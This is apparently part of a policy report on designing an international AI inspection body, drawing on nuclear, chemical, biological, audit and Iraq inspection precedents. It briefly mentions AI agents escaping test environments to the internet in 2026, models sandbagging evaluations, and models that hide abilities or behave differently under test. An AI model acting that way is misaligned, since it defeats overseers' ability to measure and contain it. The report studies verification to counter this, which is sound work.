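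Harack and colleagues are probably more hopeful because one of their schemes doesn't require new AI chips to replace the old ones first. Companies would add separate checking equipment to existing data centres. The countries involved would also build a data centre that all of them had examined and could trust to check computations without revealing anyone's secrets. Nobody has yet shown that rivals would accept such a building, but engineers could test most of its parts within a few years.

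Regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have so far relied on developers' own figures for training records. Researchers have proposed a better method called proof of learning. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used in between. An inspector chooses an interval, repeats the training from the earlier copy and checks whether the result matches the later copy closely enough. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run.

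Existing versions of the method are not provably secure, and a genuine record of one training run doesn't rule out a second, secret run. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for all the company's computing time. They would also need somewhere to repeat the training without taking away the company's model or data, which is one reason for the jointly trusted data centre.

Tests of models are the most widely used tools in the table, but they are the hardest to interpret. Two institutes can test the same model honestly and get different results, whereas a meter reading of 20 megawatts means much the same everywhere. Harack and colleagues also list sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test or its developer makes it do badly, among the open-ended problems of evaluation. For now, an inspector can report that a test found a dangerous ability, but can rarely say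 with confidence that a model doesn't have one.

Most of the hardware measures are meant to find or limit training, so they would have been little help with the escapes of 2026. Ansari finds almost no research on checking how companies run finished models. To check this, a body would have to begin with old-fashioned inspection of test set-ups, network connections and logs.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools and discusses three in detail. The most feasible is a database of public information. The IAEA's version searches news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media twice a day and tags each item by country and facility. Analysts then each spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding entries. An AI version could track models, chip shipments and new data centres,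 and independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. The IAEA introduced a voluntary scheme after the discoveries in Iraq so that states could report nuclear trade and materials beyond what their agreements required. AI companies already publish some information about their models, and they could also report incidents, outside audits and summaries of their computing use.

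Krawec gives the lowest rating to a complete inventory of the hardware in a data centre, because no international authority can demand the list. This is technically the easiest of the three tools to understand, since a company already knows which chips it owns. A treaty would quickly solve the problem of authority, but it would not speed up the design of a secure chip.

The IAEA compares what states declare with what its inspectors find and what analysts learn from public sources, so a false declaration would have to pass several checks to go undetected. An AI body could start doing this with imperfect tools, provided it said openly how imperfect they were.

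### A plausible first stage

A group of willing states could open a preparatory body with a joint resolution and an agreement with the host country. They would still need a short text saying what the body should learn to check. For the first two years, it would be enough to learn to check whether a test environment really keeps an agent off the open internet and whether a data centre has carried out a large training run that its owner didn't declare. The first check addresses the incidents of 2026, and any future treaty would probably have to cover the second.

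About 60 staff would be a reasonable start. Perhaps 25 would test models, 12 would specialise in chips, networks and data centres, 7 would analyse public information, 8 would protect the laboratory and its files, and 8 would handle legal work and administration. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support staff of four, while Britain's AI institute has more than 60. A much smaller team could write reports about methods but would struggle to test them.

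The laboratory would need two separate areas. In one, staff would test agents on machines with no physical connection to the internet, because the inspectorate would lose its authority at once if an agent escaped during a test. The other would hold company secrets, and nobody could enter it alone or bring in a phone. Developers and member states should be able to examine the building before they send anything to it.

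Testing a model takes much less computing power than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes about a terabyte of memory. One or two servers with eight advanced AI chips each can hold it, with some memory left over for running it. Twenty servers, or 160 chips, could run ten to twenty copies at once, enough to give an agent hundreds of attempts at a task within a few days. The body could rent more servers for special projects, but it should own the machines that handle secrets.

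In the first year, the staff could do work that doesn't require any company's cooperation. They could test models with published weights, build Krawec's database, and compare satellite images and electricity data with what companies say about their data centres.

Pilot visits could begin in the second year at publicly owned supercomputers. Several likely member states have one, and no AI company would have to agree to the visits. As in Namibia, one team would hide something for another to find, such as a training run split into dozens of small jobs or a forgotten network connection. Wasil, Reed and colleagues recommend such exercises, in which people try to get around a verification system. The hosts should run innocent heavy computing on some visits so the inspectors also learn how often they raise false alarms.

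The body would then ask companies to volunteer for inspection visits. Mistral AI, a French developer that signed the Paris declaration, would be an obvious choice. From two or three visits, the body would learn what company lawyers object to, how long it takes to check a test environment, and which records the inspectors need.

By the end of the second year, the body should publish its method, including its failures. Test-ban monitors can state the size of explosion their network can identify, and nuclear inspectors know how much missing plutonium should alarm them. An AI inspectorate needs similar figures, such as the smallest undeclared training run it would find nine times out of ten. It can keep individual test questions secret and still explain how it chooses, runs and scores them.

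The resolution, the laboratory, the database, the tests of open models and the exercises at public supercomputers need no treaty. A visit to a company needs its consent and a confidentiality contract, and a visit to an American company may also need the US government's approval. The host country should grant the staff legal immunity before they store much secret material.

Only a treaty could make every developer submit a hardware inventory, admit inspectors it would rather keep out, or install monitoring equipment.

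The main danger is that governments might be content with the preparatory body and never give it these powers. A bigger laboratory wouldn't prevent that, but the founders could require the secretariat to draft inspection rules during the pilot visits and put them to a vote on a fixed date, while the problems inspectors had met were still fresh.

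## What gives inspectors access to companies, models and sites

A company that volunteers for an inspection can end it when the questions become awkward. To keep its access, an international body needs a chain of legal permissions that runs from a treaty between governments down to the employee who unlocks the server room. Different authorities control these permissions, and any one of them can stop a visit.

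### From the treaty to the server room

Before a Brazilian engineer who works for the body can examine a test environment at a company in San Francisco, the United States must have promised in a treaty to admit her and to let her see that environment. Iraq had made no such promise to the nuclear inspectors at Tuwaitha for the buildings that mattered.

An inspection treaty binds the American government but not the companies to be inspected. In the United States, an official who wants to search business premises generally needs the owner's consent or a warrant, and a foreign inspector has no greater right of entry. Congress therefore has to pass a law that requires companies to admit inspectors and sets out when a court should issue a warrant if a company refuses.

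Putting a treaty's inspection rules into national law can take years. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and the Commerce Department took until the end of 1999 to write the rules for companies. International inspectors made their first visits to American industrial plants in 2000. By then, they had been inspecting chemical companies in other countries for three years. The American law also contains two exceptions that are not in the treaty. It lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it requires any samples the inspectors take to stay in the country.

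The next step is a facility agreement, which covers a single site. It specifies which rooms the inspectors may enter, who escorts them, what equipment they bring, where they lock up their notes and, for AI, how much computing power the company must give them. Without one, the two sides argue over these details once the inspectors arrive, as the Americans and Soviets did over the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk.

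The engineer also has to get into the country. Inspection bodies usually send each member a list of their inspectors, and the member can strike names off it. The chemical treaty gives a state 30 days to object, after which it must issue visas valid for at least two years, so it can't delay a particular visit by holding up a visa. Nuclear inspections have a similar procedure, and Iran used it in 2023 to bar several of the most experienced people on the team. That was legal, but it hurt the inspections about as much as refusing access to a site would have. Once the engineer is in the country, immunity prevents the police from searching or seizing her laptop and the company from suing her.

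AI inspectors also have to deal with export controls, which most older inspection regimes could ignore. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, and the later dispute over British testing, show how easily the US government can use such powers. A treaty would need to exempt inspectors explicitly, because otherwise a company could comply with it only by breaking its own country's law.

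Finally, confidentiality rules bind inspectors even after they leave the job. Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they resign, and a special commission hears complaints about leaks. But under the treaty, the organisation is not liable if an employee breaks the rules. If an AI inspection body had the same rule, a company whose model leaked through an inspector could claim only against that inspector, who could not pay for the loss. Companies will probably ask for a compensation fund, and granting one would be reasonable.

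### What an AI inspector might ask to see

Access to an AI company can mean anything from typing questions into its public product to examining the internals of the model behind it. The table lists eight kinds, with a possible form of managed access for each. Several of these forms are still ideas that nobody has tried in an inspection.

| What the inspector sees | What it could show | Secret at risk | Possible managed access |
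|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the released model | What customers can get it to do | Behaviour that a rival could copy by training on the answers | A cap on the number of questions |
| Answers from a version without safeguards | The most the model can do | Dangerous instructions in the answers | Tests in a closed room, from which only scores leave |
| The model's internal workings | Whether it hides an ability or behaves differently under test | Its design | Inspectors submit an analysis program and get back only agreed results |
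| The weights | Whether the model under test is the one in use | The whole product | A fingerprint that inspectors watch the company's server compute |
| Training records | How much computing a run took, and whether the records have gaps | Training methods and data sources | Inspectors pick short stretches to check and see summaries of the rest |
| Test environments and their logs | Whether an agent had a route to the internet | Security weaknesses, customers' data | Reading on site only, limited to the dates of the test |
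| Data centres | How many chips there are, and what they seem to be doing | Tenants' identities, the building's weak points | Inspectors choose halls at random, and tenants' labels stay covered |
| Staff | Projects and accidents that nobody declared | Unreleased plans | Agreed topics, with no manager in the room |

Inspectors will seldom need to take away a copy of a model's weights, the company's most valuable secret, because they can test the model by sending it questions and reading its answers. A slow connection would help prevent the weights from being copied. At one megabit per second, a link can easily carry test questions and answers, but copying a terabyte, roughly the size of a trillion-parameter model's weights, takes about 93 days.

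Each layer of protection also gives a dishonest company a way to hide things. If the inspectors' analysis program runs on the company's own servers, the company can tamper with the result, and chips that could prove what they computed are years away. If inspectors see logs only for the dates of a declared test, they'll miss a test the company ran the following week. For each question, the body has to decide how much uncertainty it will accept in exchange for getting any access.

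Inspectors would have needed fairly modest access to investigate the escapes of 2026. Network settings, logs and talks with the engineers who set up the tests would probably have shown them how an agent reached the internet.

Interviews are easy to undervalue because they need no new technology. But an employee who has signed a confidentiality contract, and whose manager knows she is talking, won't say much unless national law protects her from dismissal and lawsuits. This kind of access therefore depends more on national law than on anything the inspectors do.

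### Chemical plants and the unused challenge

The chemical industry has had international inspectors longer than any other large private industry outside nuclear power. Plants that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities declare their activities every year through their governments. The secretariat picks a plant and gives it 48 hours' notice if its chemicals could easily become weapons, or five days' notice if they are ordinary ones. A small team gets a safety briefing, tours the plant, compares the equipment and records with the declaration, and writes up its findings before leaving. At a plant with ordinary chemicals, this takes no more than a day.

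Chemical weapons inspectors check only whether a plant does what it declared and whether it makes any banned chemical. When they take a sample, they can set their instrument to compare it with a library of relevant substances and report only the matches, so they don't see the company's other products. AI inspectors would benefit from a similar tool, but there is no reference library for identifying dangerous hacking ability.

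Before the pandemic, the organisation carried out about 240 industry inspections a year among roughly 5,000 plants. That averages about one visit per plant every twenty years, though inspectors visit the riskiest plants much more often. A frontier AI body with five to ten companies to inspect could visit each one every month.

Chemical companies accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they had helped to design them. In 1989 the Australian government brought officials and chemical companies from dozens of countries together in Canberra, and several governments ran trial inspections at working plants before negotiators finished the text. The industry also needed to repair its reputation, because the 1984 leak at Bhopal had killed thousands of people and Western firms had sold Iraq materials for its chemical weapons. By the time the US Senate voted on the treaty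 in 1997, the main American chemical trade association was lobbying for it.

The association also had money at stake. Members of the treaty would soon have to stop trading certain chemicals with countries outside it, and the association estimated that the United States could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if it stayed out. So American companies did consent to inspectors, but they faced a trade penalty if their country refused to join.

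A challenge inspection can reach any site in a member state, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. Wasil and colleagues describe an Executive Council of 41 states that sits above the secretariat. The council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 states, vote against it within 12 hours, so an accused state can't block one with the support of a few allies. The host can negotiate over what the inspectors see, but it must let them inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival. It may cover equipment, log off computers and clear papers from desks, as long as it finds another way to answer the inspectors' question.

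As far as public records show, no state has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. Russia's alleged use of chemical weapons in Ukraine was one occasion for a request, but the United States responded with sanctions of its own, as Wasil notes. A state that requests a challenge inspection has to make its accusation in public and may have to reveal how it learned of the site. If the inspectors then find nothing, perhaps because the accused state used the 108 hours to clean up, that state can claim to be innocent. It may also request a challenge inspection in return.

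Supporters say the procedure deters cheating even though nobody uses it. This could be true but is almost impossible to test. It seems clearer that a right becomes harder to use the longer it goes unused, because the first state to invoke it would break with long custom. An AI inspection body should therefore make short-notice visits routine, with a few each year chosen by lot, so that a visit does not imply an accusation.

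AI inspections would have to move faster than inspections of chemical plants, because an administrator can delete a log in a minute, while cleaning a plant takes days and tends to leave traces. A company's duty to preserve records would have to begin when it receives notice of an inspection, and copies of the most important logs should already be stored where the company can't access them.

### How the biological protocol failed

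Governments came close to creating an inspectorate for biological weapons at about the same time. From 1995 a group of them negotiated a protocol to add the checks the Biological Weapons Convention lacked. By the spring of 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft of about 200 pages. States would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain vaccine factories. A new organisation would have made random visits to declared sites and investigated suspected breaches.

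The body would have given about two weeks' notice of random visits, and the host would have decided how much the visitors saw. These mild terms were largely a concession to drug companies, above all in the United States, and to the officials who shared their worries.

A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of bacteria that it spent years improving. A weapons inspector could carry it off on a cotton swab, or learn a good deal from the temperature and timing of a fermentation. An inspection could also hurt an innocent company, because the same tanks can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and news of the visit could frighten patients and investors. Under a 1992 agreement between the United States, Britain and Russia, Russian experts visited Pfizer sites in the United States in 1994 and treated ordinary features of them as suspicious. The American drug companies' trade association afterwards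 opposed routine visits and wanted investigations to go ahead only if a majority of states approved.

On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the negotiators that his government rejected the draft protocol and that no amendment would make it acceptable. He argued that it would not help catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Wasil and colleagues list this concern for proprietary information among their lessons for AI. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed in that form.

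The two American complaints, that the visits were too weak and that they were too intrusive, could both be true. A weapons maker with two weeks' notice can remove the evidence, while an honest company has no reason to move its secrets and so leaves them where inspectors might see them. Britain and some other countries had carried out practice visits and thought that managed access could protect companies well enough. They were probably right about most factories, but practice visits to willing hosts can't show how well the method works when a host is trying to cheat.

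The protocol had other obstacles besides industry. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory made from commercial parts, and planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax, all to study possible threats. The government said this was legal defensive research, but inspectors would still have had many questions about it, and the protocol would have required the United States to declare at least some of its biodefence work. States also disagreed over export controls. China, Iran and several others wanted the protocol to loosen them, and the United States and its allies refused.

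So drug companies were only part of the reason the protocol failed. They gave a respectable argument to a government that had its own reasons for secrecy, and hardly any organised American industry argued for the protocol. This could easily happen again with AI, because the companies that build frontier models also work for defence and intelligence agencies.

### American inspectors in Chinese audit firms

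The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American body that inspects audit firms, gained access in China by threatening the companies those firms audit. Its inspectors wanted the auditors' working papers for Chinese companies listed on American exchanges. Chinese law requires many such records to stay in China, and its rules on state secrets limit what foreigners may see, as The Accountant explains. According to the PCAOB (2022), China had obstructed its inspections for more than a decade.

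In 2020, the year the Chinese coffee chain Luckin admitted inventing sales, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the Act, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) would decide each year whether a foreign government was blocking its inspections of auditors. If inspections were blocked for three years in a row, American exchanges would have to stop trading the shares of every company that used the uninspected auditors. The PCAOB (2021) announced in December 2021 that it could not inspect completely in mainland China or Hong Kong. The Office of Senator Rick Scott (2025) puts the number of Chinese companies affected by the law at more than 200.

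The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's fact sheet, *Statement of Protocol*, describes a general text with two further agreements attached, one for inspections and one for investigations. The PCAOB had set three conditions: it alone would choose what to inspect, its staff would see complete audit papers and keep what they needed, and they could question anyone who had worked on an audit.

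China got some managed access in return. Chinese regulators pass the papers to the Americans and take part in interviews, according to Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022). Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between US PCAOB and Chinese Authorities* notes that inspectors can view certain "restricted data" only in a closed session, but they see it without deletions and can keep it where their work requires.

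The PCAOB then tested whether China would keep its promise. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) says they deliberately chose kinds of audits that China had refused to open before, including those of large state-owned enterprises. They began with five audits at two firms and added three more as they learned about the firms' work, which also showed that they could change their selection without asking permission. They requested the documents in two batches to see whether the Chinese side would meet both deadlines. It did, and on 15 December the board withdrew its finding of obstruction.

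The fact sheet credits the threat of a trading ban. The order of events supports this, although an agency reporting its own success to Congress has a motive to say so. China's regulators had refused for years, then agreed within two years of the law. The threat also drove some companies away. Two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina, China Life and three other state-owned companies announced they would leave the New York exchange. Their working papers may have been among those Beijing least wanted foreigners to read.

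In the eight audits, the inspectors found what they called "unacceptable rates of deficiencies", according to Caixin's *U.S. Audit Watchdog Finds Deficiencies in First China Inspection* (2023), although the PCAOB had said earlier that first inspections in other countries turn up similar numbers. Later that year the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. In July 2025 it barred a small Hong Kong firm that had worked on Luckin's accounts. The outgoing chair presented that case as a use of the new access, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

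In a letter that same month, Senator Scott and the chairman of the House committee on China complained that the agreement lets the Chinese government control access and withhold certain kinds of information. That contradicts the PCAOB, which said in 2022 that it had received everything it asked for. They named no document that China had withheld. But if Chinese officials handle every document first, the inspectors can't easily prove that nothing is missing.

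The Securities and Exchange Commission's chairman, Paul Atkins, raised the same doubt in February 2026, when he told a Senate hearing that a newly appointed PCAOB would look at whether it had "robust access", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). Roland's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026) reported a suspicion that China may be gaming the deal.

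The access has nonetheless lasted. In October 2026 the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, became the first head of the board to visit mainland China. During the four-day visit he watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the head of China's securities regulator, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side again said it would not lower its standards for inspections in China.

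The threat of a trading ban also remains, and at the end of 2022 Congress cut the waiting time before a ban from three years to two. An AI company would go through several generations of models in two years, so a similar law for AI would need a waiting time measured in weeks.

### How the nuclear agency lost access in Iran

Iran shows how a state can limit inspectors' access without leaving the treaty that provides for it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA had more access in Iran than ever before. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran at first kept to the deal after the United States left in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, as IAEA reports confirmed, but began to reduce its compliance as the sanctions took effect. It stopped the extra inspections in 2021, removed cameras in 2022 and barred experienced inspectors in 2023, though routine visits to declared sites continued.

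On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and the United States joined the bombing of its nuclear sites. Within weeks Iran passed a law that suspended cooperation with the IAEA and required inspectors to get approval from its top security council, and the inspectors left the country. The law contradicted Iran's treaty duty to accept inspections, which was still in force.

Iran and the IAEA agreed in September 2025 on practical steps for inspectors to return. By November the inspectors had gone back to several sites the attacks had spared, as Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran* reported, but not to the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

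Iran has restored very little access since. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026, the same month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. According to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency asked Iran to consider "incremental steps" in a confidential report that reached the press on 13 November. Two days later a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, replied that inspectors would not return to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was over for good. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that he suspected the agency wanted to see how well American weapons had worked.

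His suspicion is self-serving but not absurd, because a report on which underground halls survived would help anyone planning another strike. Confidentiality rules can reassure a state that fears for its trade secrets, but they do much less for one that expects its enemies to read the report and attack again with bigger bombs.

Everyone outside Iran now knows less about its nuclear programme. When the first attack came, Iran held an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran can now confirm where it is. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing began first. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). In October the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, told the Security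 Council that he had seen no sign of Iran repairing the damaged plants, presumably relying on satellite images, but he could not say what had happened to the uranium.

Libnanews points out that a failure to verify Iran's nuclear material is not evidence that Iran has diverted any of it, a distinction that governments under threat tend to blur. An AI inspection body that lost access to a laboratory should say what it last saw there and when, so that nobody mistakes the lack of new findings for an accusation or a clean report.

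### Whether consent or pressure worked better

The chemical industry came closest to consenting to inspections, though the trade penalty helped, and its inspections have lasted the longest. Pressure gave inspectors access to the Chinese audit firms, and they still have it four years later. In Iran, economic pressure helped produce the deal that gave inspectors their best access, but they lost most of it after military pressure. The United States faced no comparable pressure to accept the biological protocol and refused it.

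Four cases from such different fields can't settle much, but when threats succeeded, the state under threat could end them by admitting inspectors. China knew which three conditions it had to meet, who would judge them and when, and the PCAOB withdrew its finding as soon as it was satisfied. Iran kept its side of the 2015 deal for a while after the United States reneged, and stopped when compliance no longer gained it much. Iran's terms for access now include the end of a war, which the IAEA can't deliver.

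The American threat also worked because Chinese companies wanted something that the United States controlled. No government has similar leverage over the United States in AI. Washington and Beijing could each pressure their own companies, for instance by refusing government contracts to a developer that kept inspectors out. Between countries, the chemical treaty's trade rule is a more useful model. A similar rule for frontier models would put no real pressure on countries unless most of the large markets had joined, so it would help more with keeping members than with recruiting the first ones.

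Inspectors need a company's consent as well as legal pressure, because a company under orders can open only what the law names and volunteer nothing else. In the chemical weapons negotiations, industry's cooperation in the Canberra conference and the trial inspections gave negotiators procedures that plant managers had already tried. An AI inspection body with only a court order would have to rely on unwilling staff to learn where the logs are.

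### Chemical companies or drug companies

AI companies have some of the chemical industry's reasons to accept inspectors. They work in large, fixed buildings. Accidents have damaged their reputation, and their customers want somebody independent to vouch for them. The leading firms might also welcome rules that bind their competitors equally. The heads of ten companies signed the non-binding Paris declaration, showing more goodwill than drug companies did in the 1990s.

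AI companies' secrets resemble those of drug companies. A model's weights, like a strain of bacteria, take enormous investment to develop and are small enough to steal. A hint about how a company trained its model could save a rival months of work. AI companies also share drug companies' fear of false alarms, and have more reason to, because two honest teams testing the same model can disagree about whether it is dangerous.

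Inspection delays are harder on AI companies than on chemical or drug companies. A chemical process may stay profitable for decades and a patent protects a drug for years, but a frontier model may lead its competitors for only a few months. A company that had to delay a release by three weeks for an inspection could lose much of the value of being first. It will object less if its competitors have to wait too, which is another argument for common rules. It will also object less if inspectors do most of their work during development instead of just before the launch.

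The risk to a company's secrets depends on what inspectors examine. Counting chips in a data centre, or checking whether a test environment has a way out, is like inspecting a chemical plant, because the question is narrow and the company can physically cover what it needs to keep secret. Examining how a company trained its model is more like inspecting a drug laboratory, because what inspectors need to learn may be what the company needs to keep secret. Negotiators would do well to ask first for access to the buildings and test logs. They can let the weights stay on the company's own machines and postpone access to training methods until some inspections have taken place without leaks.

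## What keeps inspectors independent

Before a company opens its test logs, it will want assurance that the inspectors don't work for a competitor or a foreign intelligence service, and the governments that read the report will want assurance that nobody softened it. Nobody can measure inspectors' loyalty directly, so the founders of an inspection body have to focus on the arrangements that could weaken that loyalty.

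Inspectors' independence depends most on five things: who appoints and removes the head, who employs the inspectors, who chooses the sites, who can change a report before the member states see it, and where the evidence comes from. A body can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, an inspector with a UN contract isn't neutral if one government picks every site she visits.

Because rival states distrust each other's testers, an international body has to be independent of the companies' home governments and the states that fund it, as well as of the companies themselves.

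### The auditors' checklist

National audit offices, which check how governments spend public money, have long experience of this problem because they depend on the governments they audit. In 2007 their world association, INTOSAI, agreed on eight principles. INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* sets them out, and PASAI's *8 Pillars of Independence*, from the association of Pacific audit offices, lists them in short form. ("SAI" stands for supreme audit institution, the formal name for such an office.)

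1. A legal framework that works in practice. A constitution or law protects the office, and the government respects it.
2. An independent head, with a secure term and legal immunity for the normal work of the job.
3. A broad mandate and full discretion, so that the office decides what to examine and how.
4. Unrestricted access to information.
5. A right and a duty to report. The office needs no permission to report, and it can't keep an awkward finding to itself.
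6. Freedom over the content and timing of reports, so that no minister can edit one or hold it back until after an election.
7. Follow-up, which means that somebody checks what happened to the recommendations.
8. Control over its own money, management and staff. IDI's *What is SAI independence* explains that an audit office should be able to ask parliament directly for its budget.

An AI inspection body could adopt most of INTOSAI's principles unchanged. The fourth, unrestricted access to information, is the hardest to adopt because managed access restricts what inspectors see. The body would have to give up unrestricted access but insist on deciding what to request. INTOSAI concedes that no audit office meets all the detailed provisions behind the principles, so they are more useful for finding weak points than as a pass-or-fail test.

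The principles don't cover inspectors on loan from foreign governments, because a national audit office normally hires its own staff. They also protect an auditor's right to obtain information but don't guard against informants with motives of their own. Both problems damaged the UN's inspections in Iraq.

### The two commissions in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles until December 1998. A year later the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which inspected Iraq for less than four months, from November 2002 to March 2003.

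| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the head | The UN Secretary-General | The Secretary-General, with the Security Council's approval |
| Who employed the inspectors | Mostly their own governments | The UN |
| Who chose the sites | The executive chairman and his chief inspectors | A planning division under the executive chairman |
| Who could change a report | The executive chairman | The executive chairman, with advice from a college of commissioners |
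| Where evidence came from | Inspections, with images, equipment and intelligence from governments | Inspections, satellite images it bought, and intelligence from governments that got none in return |

UNSCOM had to start within weeks and had no regular budget, so it borrowed nearly everything. Governments paid almost all of its staff, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane painted in UN colours. One advantage was that many countries sent their best experts, at least in the early years, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*. These inspectors supervised the destruction of large numbers of chemical weapons and found enough evidence to make Iraq admit to parts of a biological weapons programme.

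In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Saddam Hussein's government. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of their work. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied everything, saying, "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" (RFE/RL, *Iraq*, 1999).

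The *Washington Post* published a more damaging story in March, based on unnamed officials and classified documents. Gellman (1999) wrote that for three years American intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's teams without telling UNSCOM. Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* adds that American technicians hid antennas in equipment they had installed, to intercept Iraqi commanders' messages that had nothing to do with banned weapons. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the White House replied that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM knew. Butler may well have been sincere, because the head of a borrowed staff can't easily find out whether its members also work for someone else.

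The inspections had already ended when the disclosures came out, because UNSCOM had left Iraq just before American and British air strikes. But the disclosures made it very hard to argue for sending the same organisation back. Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years while lying to them about its weapons, and now it had a credible example.

UNMOVIC's founders tried to prevent a repetition. Under the plan in United Nations (2000), most inspectors became UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. The commission could use experts paid by governments only in special circumstances and with its chairman's approval. A small share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for all this. This funding was not entirely new, because UNSCOM had received 0.8 per cent of the same revenue since 1996. Iraq's money didn't compromise either commission, because the UN controlled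 the account and Iraq couldn't stop the payments over an unwelcome report.

UNMOVIC trained all its inspectors for several weeks, whereas UNSCOM's had mostly learned on the job. UNMOVIC bought its own equipment and satellite images, although it still used surveillance planes that governments provided free. It also had a reserve list of trained people from more than 50 countries, so Iraq could not accuse every team of serving a hidden agenda. In less than four months, its inspectors made 731 visits to 411 sites.

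The most important benefit was probably that UNMOVIC could contradict powerful governments. In February 2003, while the American and British governments insisted that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions. His report didn't prevent the invasion, but American search teams later found no stockpiles either.

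The change left UNMOVIC with less experience. By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, partly because there had been no inspections for more than a year. Only a few countries have people who have made biological or chemical weapons in bulk, and UNMOVIC struggled to hire enough of them. Those it had were needed both for inspections in Iraq and for writing reports in New York.

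Governments could send intelligence to UNMOVIC through one office, but UNMOVIC gave them nothing back except questions and a general idea of what information would help. This probably reduced the intelligence it received. UNMOVIC acknowledges that the policy may have discouraged some governments from sharing, though it couldn't tell how much they held back. Even after the war, Washington refused to provide classified information that UNMOVIC would have needed to confirm what had become of suspected weapons sites, according to World Politics Review.

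UNMOVIC's inspectors depended less on individual governments than UNSCOM's had, but UNMOVIC was not fully independent. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued that the Security Council had limited UNMOVIC's independence by taking a much larger part in its management. Its chairman also needed the approval of the most powerful governments. When Secretary-General Kofi Annan proposed Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, Russia, China and France objected, and Hans Blix got the job instead.

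An AI body could get some of UNSCOM's advantages without repeating its mistake. It could borrow experts from governments to design tests and train staff, but directly employ all inspectors who enter a company and everyone who signs a finding. It should also start hiring early. UNMOVIC had more than two years to prepare only because Iraq refused to admit its inspectors.

### How the chemical weapons organisation lost its director

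José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 1997. In 2000, a year before his first term ended, its members reappointed him without opposition for a second term due to end in May 2005.

Early in 2002 the United States asked for the removal of José Bustani, head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, accusing him of mismanaging its money and staff. The organisation was short of money, partly because members paid late. Bustani said the real reason was that he was trying to persuade Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iraq would then have had to admit his inspectors while the United States was building its case for war. American officials denied this. The timing supports Bustani's explanation, but the complaints about his management could also have been genuine.

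A motion of no confidence failed in the executive council that March. The United States then called a special conference of all the members, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Brazil, China and Russia were among those that voted against. Abstentions did not count, so the motion easily got the two-thirds majority it needed. The members had unanimously reappointed Bustani two years earlier, and only about a third of the organisation's roughly 145 members voted to remove him.

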